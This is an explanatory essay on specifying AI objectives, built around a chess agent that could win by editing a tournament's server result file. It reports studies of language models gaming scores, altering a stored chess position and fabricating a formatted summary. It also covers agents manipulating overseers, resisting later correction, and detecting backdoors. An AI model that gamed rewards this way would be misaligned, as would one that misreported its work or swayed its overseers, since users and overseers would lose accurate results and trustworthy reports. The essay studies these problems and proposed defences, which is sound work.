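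The researchers trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, on lists of moves. They used six sets of training games: three of random legal moves, one of high-quality games, one of games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and one of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each set they used four training methods. The basic method trained the model to predict the next item in the list, and a second taught it the whole range of legal moves. The other two were versions of these in which the model also learned to report the board.

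In the test, an attacker chose White's moves and the model chose Black's. The attacker had to play legally, and it won if the model made an illegal move or wrongly announced the end of the game. Each model played 1,000 games, starting from the first ten moves of games in the model's training set. The strongest attacker looked one move ahead. For each legal move, it checked the probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, then played the move that made this probability highest.

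For models trained only to predict the next item, the results include these:

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Failures against random legal moves | Failures against the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% of games | 99.6% of games |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 11% | just under 40% |

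None of the 24 models was sound. The model trained on human games looks by far the best, but partly because the positions were familiar. When Balogh and Jelasity began the games with 20 random legal moves, the strongest attacker succeeded 67 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent with 60. The rules are the same in every position, so a model that had learned them would not have got so much worse.

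Against the model trained on ten million random games, the attacker forced an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games, and in the rest of its successes the model announced the end of a game that wasn't over. The second kind of failure matters for an agent that is supposed to win, because it has to know when checkmate has occurred. Balogh and Jelasity also gave the models complete games that ended in checkmate or stalemate. The model trained on human games predicted the ending after the last move, and nowhere earlier, in only 31 per cent of them. The model trained on Stockfish's games did so in 25 per cent, even though all its training games were played to the end, so the resignations that end many human games can't be the whole explanation.

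Many models also became extremely unreliable once a game was longer than the longest games in their training data, about 150 moves. The number of moves so far is a feature of the record and has almost no effect on which moves are legal.

### A correct board that the model doesn't use

Balogh and Jelasity also tested the internal board. One of their attackers chose the legal move that would make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This attack should have been effective if the model relied on that board to choose its moves. Against the model trained on ten million random games, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for an attacker that moved at random.

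Teaching the models to report the board didn't help either. For the same training games, it raised the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces from 88 per cent to almost 100 per cent, but the strongest attacker still succeeded in nearly 98 per cent of games. When the attack on the board did produce an illegal move, the probe could usually still read the correct position from the network. For the model trained on human games, only 19 per cent of these illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported, and this fell to 2 per cent for the version that had learned to report the board.

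Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states their probes extract play little or no part in most of the models' choices of move. This is well supported for the network's last layer, where they looked. But a network could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and still keep an unused copy in its last layer. Nanda and colleagues intervened at every layer, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. The illegal moves, however, don't depend on where anyone put a probe, and they show that these models' grasp of the rules is patchy.

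A network that receives the position as its input has an easier task. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, has a separate place for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. They replaced the network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. In puzzles with White to move, the effect was unusually large at the square where White's second move would land, although that move was still two turns away. On average, the change was large enough to cut a 50 per cent probability of the right first move, for example, to 13 per cent. Leela therefore uses information stored square by square. But its designers gave it the board, so this doesn't show that it could work out the position from a record by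 itself.

### The same position in another notation

If a system tracks the position, changing the notation should make little difference. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on two versions of Othello with the same rules. In the second version they scrambled the names of the squares, so the name for a corner might refer to a square near the centre.

A rotation brought the network's two internal boards into close alignment. Before it, the average similarity between the directions that encoded the same square was 0.03, where 1 would mean they were identical. After it, the similarity was 0.98, while random directions reach only 0.68 when rotated to fit. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation for the whole network, applied it to the activity from ordinary games, and let the network continue. When they applied the rotation at any layer except the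 last, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly.

This is good evidence of one internal position with two encodings. The rotation was fitted on some games and tested on others, and it is too simple a map to produce much of the correspondence itself. However, the network had seen 20 million games in each notation, and nobody would get that much practice with an encoding that an agent invents.

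General-purpose language models have been trained on plenty of chess. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six of them the same 500 positions in two forms, Forsyth–Edwards Notation and a prose list of pieces and squares with exactly the same information. They counted a model's two evaluations of a position as consistent if they differed by no more than 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight. GPT-5.1 was consistent for 97.4 per cent of positions and Grok 4.1 Fast for 54.2 per cent, with the other four in between.

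The higher figures are less impressive than they look. The positions came from the first 8 to 20 moves of real games, counting both players' moves, when the sides are often nearly level. A model that called every opening roughly equal would pass. A harder test used positions without pawns, which keep their value when you turn the board through 180 degrees. No model was consistent for more than 10.6 per cent of these pairs. In 818 answers, a model rejected the rotated position because one side supposedly had two or more kings, although each side had exactly one. The models were misreading the notation, so they never got as far as judging the position. (Only one of the six reasoned at length before answering, and each saw every input once, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between answers.)

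Pictures give a similar result. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, asked 21 models the same multiple-choice questions about chess positions, with the position either as text or as an image of a board:

| Model | Correct from text | Correct from an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2% | 58.6% |

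A model can score similarly on text and images and still answer the same questions differently. Across chess and three other subjects, GPT-5 answered 80.4 per cent of questions correctly from text and 63.2 per cent from images, and its two answers agreed on 62.7 per cent of questions. On four-option questions, two unrelated systems with those scores would both be right 0.804 × 0.632 ≈ 51 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong option about 2 per cent of the time. They would therefore agree on about 53 per cent of questions, only somewhat less than GPT-5 did. Some questions are easier than others in both forms, which would raise the agreement even between unrelated systems.

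The best notation varies with the model. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that Grok 3 Mini played about equally well with three text formats for the board, while o4-mini did 15 per cent better with a board drawn in plain letters than with one drawn in chess symbols, and better still with Forsyth–Edwards Notation. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language models made fewer illegal moves in the notation used in chess books than in the coordinates that chess programs exchange, probably because more of their training text uses the book notation. The rules and the position were the same in both cases, so the differences probably came from how familiar the models were with each notation.

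The most direct test is to change the position slightly and see whether the answer changes. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers trained a vision-language model on a million chess puzzles and then altered one piece so that a different move became best. The model still gave the old move 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a model that answered by drawing the move on a picture of the board. These models are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which can also write out a position step by step or run a chess program. The test would work just as well on those systems, and a high score on ordinary puzzles cannot replace it.

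### Do different networks arrive at the same variables?

If networks with different designs all developed the same internal variables, a designer could expect to find the position in a network nobody had examined. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar kind of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They compared networks by which inputs each represents as similar. For example, a vision model may place two photographs close together, and a language model may do the same with their captions. Such agreement tends to increase as models become more capable. Huh and colleagues suggest that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and that capable models are converging on a statistical model of it.

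Later work narrows the claim. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), challenged the hypothesis on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains the worry that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which arise more easily in larger representations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement about how inputs relate to one another survives a correction for this kind of effect and generally grows with model size. The agreement is much weaker when the comparison also requires distances to match, so models do seem to converge, but on something looser than a shared map.

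Shared training data could explain much of the rest. People choose what to photograph and which features to mention in captions, so two networks trained on this data might agree because they have learned the same human habits. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need networks trained on data from very different instruments or from agents with very different interests, and such data is scarce.

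Othello avoids part of this difficulty because a computer can generate the games without human choices. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard probed several other language models and found that the original finding holds across different architectures. The theory of natural latents suggests why. In a game of random legal moves, once you know the board and whose turn it is, the earlier moves tell you nothing more about the later ones. The position therefore mediates between past and future moves, so computing it helps a network predict well. In human games, the earlier moves also reveal the players' skill and caution, so the position no longer mediates. This fits Vafa's result that the network trained on championship games treated the same board differently after different openings.

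Even perfect convergence would not solve the designer's main problem. All capable networks could share the same representations of L, the result on the board, and F, the result in the server file, and still differ in which one they pursue.

### The reward's distant cause and its nearby signal

Suppose the agent learns its goal from rewards. The organisers want White to win on the board, so they have a computer read the server file after each game and send the agent a reward of +1, 0 or −1. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on L, its distant cause, and another is that it depends on F, the nearby signal.

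In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that evidence can't settle such a question in the designer's favour. Over a thousand honest games, L and F are the same, so both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them then stay where they started:

P(F | rewards) / P(L | rewards) = P(F) / P(L)

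An agent could test whether its reward depends on the board or the file by editing the file after a loss. A reward of +1 would refute the board hypothesis. No result could support the board hypothesis over the file hypothesis in the same way, because the computer sends rewards based on what it reads in the file. The designer can say "we meant the board", but if those words affect the agent only through the rewards that follow them, the same ambiguity remains.

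The agent also has a reason to try the edit before it knows which hypothesis is right. Take White's earlier position, a rook down with an expected score of −0.80, and let p be the probability the agent gives to F. Editing raises the agent's score from −0.80 to +1 if the reward depends on the file and changes nothing if it depends on the board, so the expected gain is 1.8p. Even if p is 1 per cent, the agent gains 0.018 on average, so it will edit the file unless editing carries an expected penalty larger than that.

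The argument assumes that the agent plans ahead, treats its rewards as evidence about its goal, and has no strong initial preference for the distant cause. If it gave F a probability of one in a billion, even a tiny downside would stop it. But it is hard to see where such a preference would come from, since F is the simpler variable to read. The assumption about planning is more doubtful for present language models. Most receive rewards only in training, which changes their habits, and there is usually no reward to collect when people use them afterwards. Training could still favour habits that raise the nearby signal, and people can look for those habits directly.

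### When models can change how they are scored

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI agents, set reasoning models against a chess engine in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the models changed the stored position instead of outplaying the engine.

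That was a single toy setting, as Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, point out. They built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers and users did not intend, which they call specification gaming. None involves chess, but several have the same structure as L and F:

| Setting | What the task is for | What the score depends on |
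|---|---|---|
| Sales | making valid sales | the total in the sales tool |
| Data entry | completing tasks, one of which has an empty description | a correctly formatted answer to every task |
| Programming | solving the stated problem | passing all the tests, one of which is wrong |
| Customer service | helping customers | the ratings of customers who receive a link |

Every leading model tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

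Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with further training that included reinforcement learning. The second model gamed the score more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming and data-entry settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. But it appeared in all but one of the settings, including ones unlike the mathematics and programming problems that made up much of the training. This is roughly what you would expect if rewards strengthen whatever behaviour raises the reward signal.

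More reasoning at the time of use had a smaller effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed the score more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Instructions often helped. In the data-entry setting, telling the models to skip a task they couldn't do reduced the rate to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. Explicitly forbidding the trick reduced the rate almost to zero in the sales setting, but made much less difference in programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that a designer outside the laboratory wouldn't know every trick in advance and so couldn't forbid each one.

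### Three explanations of an edited file

Suppose a model edits the file in the tournament and the display shows "1–0". The model may have mistakenly believed that the file was the position. It may have known that White was losing and broken the rules to get the result. Or it may have read "win" literally, as an instruction to get a recorded win by any available means. The edit is consistent with all three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

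Treating the file as the position makes some sense on a chess website, where the file does hold the position. A model trained on chess mainly as text and program files might make the same assumption about a game played on a wooden board.

A few simple tests would give different results under the three explanations:

| Test | It takes the file to be the position | It knows the difference and breaks the rules | It reads "win" literally |
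|---|---|---|---|
| Ask who stands better in the game after the edit | White | Black, if it answers honestly | Black |
| Explain that the file only copies a wooden board | stops editing | may continue | may continue |
| Explain that only legal moves can win | probably stops | may continue | stops |
| Make it likelier that someone will check | no change | edits less, or hides the edit | no change |

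In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the program that would score its work, and then made up a summary in the right format. The first explanation doesn't fit this run, because the model had not confused a well-formatted answer with a real summary. Giving models permission to skip a task had a large effect, which favours the literal reading, at least for some of them. The user had asked for every task to be completed, and a model might have taken this to mean that it had to submit something.

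The programming results are harder to interpret. If a model has been told not to write code for particular tests and still keeps satisfying a wrong one, it doesn't seem merely to have misunderstood. But programmers often treat tests as the definition of what a program should do, and the model saw the same test fail after each attempt. It could have concluded that the test was right and the description was wrong, which would still be a misunderstanding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous in ways they didn't notice. They add that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the score, so the intended behaviour can't have been very hard to work out.

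Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. They very rarely said so in their visible reasoning, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle about loopholes might edit the file because it believes the puzzle's author wants it to, which is a version of the literal reading. A model that knowingly breaks rules may also lie about the position when asked.

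Looking inside the model would avoid relying on its answers. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activity can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and can separate three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples and measures only how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scores the illegal move higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best alternative description of the activity that they tried raised this to 75 per cent.

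A similar probe might show that a model still represented White as losing after editing the file. That would not rule out the first explanation, because Balogh and Jelasity's chess models represented the board correctly, but this representation had little to do with their moves. The researcher would also have to change the model's internal representation of the position and see whether its decision to edit the file changed too.

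## What can a designer do about encodings nobody foresaw?

Even if researchers could tell why a model edited the server file, the designer would still want an objective under which the edit earned no reward. Defining the position by the players' legal moves solves much of the problem, but the designer must then specify which events in the hall count as moves, and the agent can cause events that nobody considered. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with such unforeseen events.

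Any proposal has to handle the overwritten file, the second game against a beginner in the next room, and newly built devices. The devices are the hardest case because the designer wants the organisers' new electronic board to count but not the agent's lamp box.

### Keeping the agent inside the game

The most direct approach is to build an agent whose model contains only chess. Its inputs are positions, its outputs are moves, and its objective is R(h). It has no variable for the server or the spare board, so it can't make plans that involve them.

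In an online exchange about whether capable systems must have goals in the world, one participant said it seemed intuitively easy to build agents that optimise only within an ontology their designers supply. A chess program, for example, doesn't try to seize more computing power. Another participant doubted that specifying an ontology is much easier than specifying the right objective, and noted that nobody had made fundamental progress on designing an agent that would maximise the amount of diamond in the physical universe. The reply was that chess is different because its programmers can write down a whole imaginary universe.

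The reply is right about chess, but it also suggested a similar restriction for a system that builds its own model of the real world. Designers could then use labelled examples to locate human values in that model. This brings back the pointers problem, because labelled examples from honest games fit both L, the result on the board, and F, the result in the file.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay that started a similar debate, argues that a chess program isn't really trying to win. The program doesn't object when its opponent makes an illegal move, doesn't bait weak players into mistakes, and doesn't look for more games. "Trying to win" describes its choices among legal moves very well. But many utility functions would produce the same choices, and only a few of them would also favour winning by other means in the physical world. According to the essay, there is no reason to think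 training would produce one of those few.

A critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has used chess programs as an example in its warnings about AI, replied that chess programs do pursue goals and are safe only because they can do so little. You could list all their possible outputs and check each one, since chess has fewer than 2,000 distinct moves if you describe a move by its starting and ending squares and any promotion. Nobody can do this for a general system. The author answered that what matters is how narrow the training is, and that even a language model trained to play chess would not acquire a desire to win.

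The two sides would make different predictions about a chess program with access to the server. The author is probably right that a program trained only on chess would ignore the server, since it has never learned what a server is. The claim is much less convincing for general language models, because some of the reasoning models that Palisade Research tested against a chess engine changed the stored position.

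A confined program passes all three tests, because it can't edit the file, start a second game or build anything. Its weakness is that somebody else has to supply the position and connect the new electronic board. If the position comes from the server file and a fault corrupts that file, the program will play on from the wrong position without detecting the error. A designer can't use this approach for an agent that must talk to the arbiter or find its table, because that agent needs a wider model.

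One AI researcher recommends defining the reward only over sensor readings and commands to the agent's own motors, because these keep their meaning however much the rest of the agent's world model grows or changes. But de Blanc's objection to goals defined over sensory inputs applies here. If the sensor reads the server file, the agent can get the full score by overwriting that file.

### Counting only familiar encodings

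A designer who lets the agent act in the hall could list the permitted encodings and give no credit for others. If a written list is too rigid, the agent could learn a deliberately narrow concept from examples. Taylor and colleagues (2016) call this a *conservative concept*.

Suppose you show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and ask it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest rule covers only the 10,000 example screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of those exactly, so it may report that it can't make a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues want a "conservative" concept between these two, but they aren't sure the term describes a single well-defined kind of concept.

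Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a numerical example. Someone tells you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but so does "odd numbers between 3 and 19", which is narrower. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still and slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it's a list rather than a simple rule.

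A reader asked whether a conservative concept was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. The reply was that every classifier should avoid them, and that the difficulty lies in ambiguities nobody has noticed. For example, if you want a system to make safe burritos and show it one containing botulinum toxin, labeled as bad, it may still not learn to avoid ricin. A conservative concept should exclude both poisons without anyone having to think of them, because none of the burritos labeled good contained either.

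Christiano (2016) objected that this combines two different hopes. One is that the system will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as people intended, which Christiano thought hopeless. The other is only that the system will correctly predict the verdicts of a procedure that people could actually run to identify burritos. In that case, a system that can learn "definitely a burrito" already has a reason to use this concept, since it earns high rewards, so designers needn't build in conservatism separately. The objection is a good one where such a procedure exists. For the tournament, the procedure would be an honest investigation by the arbiter, which could settle most questions about the game but would have no established answer for a new kind of device.

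Whether the concept excludes the overwritten file depends on what it classifies. If it classifies the contents of files, the agent's "1–0" fits perfectly, because it is identical to every genuine "1–0". Arbital recommends drawing the boundary around the causes of what the system observes. A conservative concept of this kind would exclude the overwritten file, since in all the examples an operator had copied the result from a finished game.

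The second game is harder to exclude. It has wooden pieces, a human opponent and legal moves, so it is a very typical win. A narrow concept of winning excludes this game only if the concept specifies the table or the players, and training on games from many tournaments would teach the system to ignore both.

The lamp box fails the test, as it should, but so does the electronic board. Besides losing the result, this gives the agent an interest in which board the organisers use. If White is ahead and expects a score of 0.4, switching to an unlisted board reduces that expectation to zero, so the agent gains by obstructing the switch. If White is a rook down and expects −0.80, the agent gains by encouraging the switch, because a loss on an unlisted board doesn't count either. The designer could let the organisers extend the list, but the agent would then have a reason to influence them.

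Arbital also proposes *conservative planning*, in which the agent prefers plans that resemble ones people have already approved. To make a burrito, for example, it would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building one with tiny machines. If the only good plan contains an unusual step, the agent flags it for a person to check. This suits the electronic board well, since the organisers can approve it. But Arbital warns that a powerful agent might search for something dangerous that still counts as ordinary, and the second game is close to an example.

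### Noticing that the concept no longer fits

Asking about every unusual step would be slow. Stuart Armstrong has proposed that an agent should instead ask when its model shows that a concept has splintered. *Reward splintering for AI design* explains that a label such as "happiness" usually stands for several features that tend to occur together. *Model splintering* happens when those features stop occurring together and the label fits less well.

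Suppose a robot sorts red cubes from blue eggs, and its reward is the number of red objects it puts in the right bin. It then starts tracking shape as well as colour. Its old reward could now mean the number of red objects or the number of cubes. These are the same if all the objects are red cubes or blue eggs, but a blue cube would count only under the second version.

Armstrong describes this with a function q, which takes each state in the new model to the state it corresponds to in the old one. If R is the old reward, then a new reward R* is a *refactoring* of R when

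R*(s) = R(q(s))

for every state s that the old model covers. This resembles de Blanc's translation, but the new model may also contain states that the old one didn't cover. The reward has splintered if two natural refactorings disagree about those states.

In the tournament, L and F are two refactorings of "White won". They agree in all the honest games and first differ when the agent considers editing the file. Its model then predicts a state in which White has lost but the file reads "1–0". The two refactorings give −1 and +1 for that state, so the agent can ask which is right before it edits the file. Nobody has to foresee the edit, as long as the agent keeps considering both refactorings.

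Whether a reward splinters depends on which refactorings qualify as "natural". One refactoring counts every red object except a particular one that the robot hasn't met yet. If such rules are allowed, every reward splinters all the time. Armstrong restricts refactorings to simple ones but leaves open how to measure simplicity.

An agent can also fail to notice that a case is unusual. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs, which has learned to tell them apart by colour. It confidently labels a white cat "dog" because its set of features hasn't changed.

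Taylor and colleagues discuss KWIK ("knows what it knows"), a learning method with a precise rule for when to ask. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far and classifies a case only if they all agree. Otherwise it returns a special symbol, ⊥, and a person supplies the answer. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses asks at most N − 1 questions.

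The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct. If all of them are about files, they will agree on the wrong answer about the overwritten file. Adding hypotheses reduces this risk, but the learner must then ask more questions. If the hypotheses include all 256 ways of labelling the three-lamp box, the learner can't infer one state's label from the others, so it must ask about all eight. For a chip that stores 20 bits, it would have to ask about a million states. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient methods of this kind were known only for simple sets of hypotheses.

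*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes the further aim of extending a concept safely from one context to a more general one. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a simple video game. The player runs from left to right past monsters and lava and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward.

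Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 in which the coin could be anywhere. It often ran past the coin and kept jumping against the wall at the end. They then let an agent with their own algorithm explore 50 of the new levels without rewards. The algorithm compared what the agent saw with its earlier experience and produced two hypotheses about the reward. A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the one that showed the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels, using the matching hypothesis as its reward.

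| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, choosing at random whether to go up or down | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| New algorithm, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| New algorithm, after one human choice | 71.7% |

A single human answer produced a real improvement, and the agent turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored. But the claim in the paper's subtitle that it solves the problem is too strong, because the agent still misses the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary and belongs to a company where some of the researchers worked. And the game is easy in the most important respect, because there were only two hypotheses and one of them was right.

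A designer who foresees the problem can avoid it more easily. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for the coin wherever it was. The designer of the chess agent could include games in training where somebody has tampered with the file, but couldn't include devices that nobody has invented.

The agent can resolve the case of the second game by asking, if it has one hypothesis about this game and another about any game it plays. It can also ask whether a new device counts, so the organisers can accept the electronic board and reject the lamp box. However, the agent chooses how to describe the device when it asks.

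### Judging plans by present standards

An agent that asks people what counts has a reason to influence their answer. Demski calls such manipulation the hard version of *wireheading*. In the easy version, an agent tampers with its own reward signal.

One proposal is to judge every plan by the standards people have now. Let U₀ be the utility function that represents the organisers' present standards, and let U₁ represent whatever standards they will have after the agent acts. The agent should choose the action a that maximises

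E[U₀(outcome) | do(a)]

and not E[U₁(outcome) | do(a)]. The present standards stay fixed while the agent predicts everything else that its action will change.

Suppose White is a rook down, with an expected score of −0.80. The agent could try to persuade everyone that the server file settles the result, and then edit the file. If persuasion has a 90 per cent chance of working and failure leaves White's prospects unchanged, the plan is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.80) = 0.82 under U₁. Under U₀ it is still worth −0.80, because the organisers don't currently think that an edited file wins a game. By the same standards, the second game earns no credit.

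New devices are harder because the organisers may not have any standards for them yet. Demski thinks an AI should use models that track things well by people's own standards. That helps here if the organisers can say what would make a record trustworthy. They might say that it has to change after every move and that no player can alter it, in which case the electronic board would qualify and the lamp box wouldn't.

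The designer must also decide what "now" means. If the agent serves people as they are now, its objective changes whenever they change their minds. Demski accepts this inconsistency because the agent is only as inconsistent as the people it serves. A reader replied that a much more capable agent could do far more damage with the same inconsistency. The designer could instead fix the standards when people switch the agent on. This makes the objective stable, but the agent might resist later correction by the same people. For instance, if the organisers adopted the electronic board halfway through the event, the agent would still judge by the old rules.

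Demski also mentions an idea, probably Armstrong's, of removing the manipulative paths from the agent's model before the agent chooses an action. An agent whose model omits its influence on the organisers' opinions has no reason to try to influence them. But nobody knows how to distinguish manipulative influence from ordinary influence, such as explaining to the arbiter how the electronic board works, which also changes the arbiter's mind.

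Even if their standards are fixed, people can judge a plan only by what they understand about it. If they see a prediction that the file will read "1–0" but not how that will happen, they will approve.

### Was the result produced in the normal way?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its standard example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. People want to know whether the diamond will really be there, or whether someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to be.

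ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to start from cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers look inside the model for an explanation of why it predicts these pictures. The explanation might be that the cameras keep detecting light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts such pictures in a new case, they check whether that explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, even a perfect copy, the pictures stay the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms doesn't remain stable.

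The method looks for anomalies in how the model reaches its prediction, so an unusual input doesn't necessarily count as an anomaly. This helps in chess, where a brilliant win may contain positions nobody has seen before. The file would still read "1–0" for the normal reason, because White gave checkmate and the operator copied the result. If the agent typed "1–0" itself, the reason would be different, which is the kind of anomaly the method looks for.

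Whether the second game passes depends on what the designer sets out to explain. It fails if the designer is looking for a normal "1–0" in the tournament's server file, which the game doesn't affect, but it passes if the designer is looking for any wooden board that shows checkmate for the normal reason. The lamp box and the electronic board both use mechanisms that were absent from the trusted games, so the method would flag both. Flagging the electronic board does less harm than leaving it off a list, because a person can investigate the flag and approve the board.

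ARC's method depends on a definition of "explanation", which didn't yet exist when ARC proposed the method, and on a way to find explanations in large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers need better ways to divide a network into separate mechanisms, though they may not need to understand what each one does.

Researchers have also tested statistical detectors that need less computation. In one set of experiments, they trained language models to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. They fitted a detector to the models' internal activity on easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob answers among hard questions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector averaged 0.95 on the usual measure, which is the probability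 that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5.

But a detector could get a perfect score on this test just by noticing the name, so EleutherAI switched to two groups of names and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. This made the task harder on some sets of questions. The best detector still averaged 0.94 when it could study the whole batch of test cases first. It averaged only 0.87 when it had to judge each case as it arrived, which matters more for an agent that might tamper only once.

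*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended these tests to a second model. The same batch method that scored 0.94 on Mistral 7B scored 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On questions other than arithmetic, the average scores for Llama were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods might be useful where little is at stake. They also describe work closer to the case of the edited file, by Roger and colleagues (2023), in which a classifier learns from stories where a measurement is known to match the facts and then must detect false measurements in other stories.

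Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one game in a thousand involves tampering, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those games but also flags 5 per cent of honest ones. In a thousand games it would raise about 51 alarms on average, and only about one would be genuine.

Detection of deliberately planted mechanisms has improved. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer when it meets a trigger, such as a small checkerboard pattern in a picture. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect backdoors by making many small random changes to a network's parameters. If a new input uses the same mechanism as the trusted inputs, the changes that make the network worse on the trusted inputs should also weaken its answer to the new one. When the answer comes from a backdoor, its strength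 follows performance on the trusted inputs much less closely, because a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact and so tends to depend on the parameters in a different way.

Across seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models it scored at least 0.98 on the measure described above, even when an attacker had disguised the model's internal activity. These results are strong, but they involve backdoors that someone planted on purpose. An agent that edits a file may use the same general planning ability that it uses to win honestly, so the two behaviors could be much harder to separate.

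ARC's own project is still far from complete. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, gives about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The post says that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than even. A chess designer would need a way to define objectives by the causes of what a model observes. The post says ARC hasn't done much work on this recently, because finding any explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. In its 2026 work on automating alignment research, Anthropic still counts eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, whereas failures such as deception have public benchmarks.

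### Can the extension be automatic?

Ideally, a designer would have a program that learns a concept from examples people understand and extends it safely to cases they don't. A response to ARC's first report on eliciting latent knowledge argues that no program could do this from a limited set of examples.

The argument concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of easy cases in which people can always answer it correctly. The program must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It must also answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

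If the program is never wrong when it answers "yes", people can add its new "yes" cases to the easy set and run it again. The larger set is just as reliable, so they can keep repeating this. If the program can always find one more case, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly.

The response calls this implausible because how a concept extends to a very strange case depends on what people want the concept for. Suppose a surgical robot replaces a dog's body with its exact mirror image. All the organs work, but the dog will starve because its mirror-image molecules can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To treat mirroring as relevant to "healthy dog" but not to "diamond in the vault", a program would need information about what people value about dogs and diamonds. The examples contained only factual questions,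 so it is hard to see how the program would have got that information.

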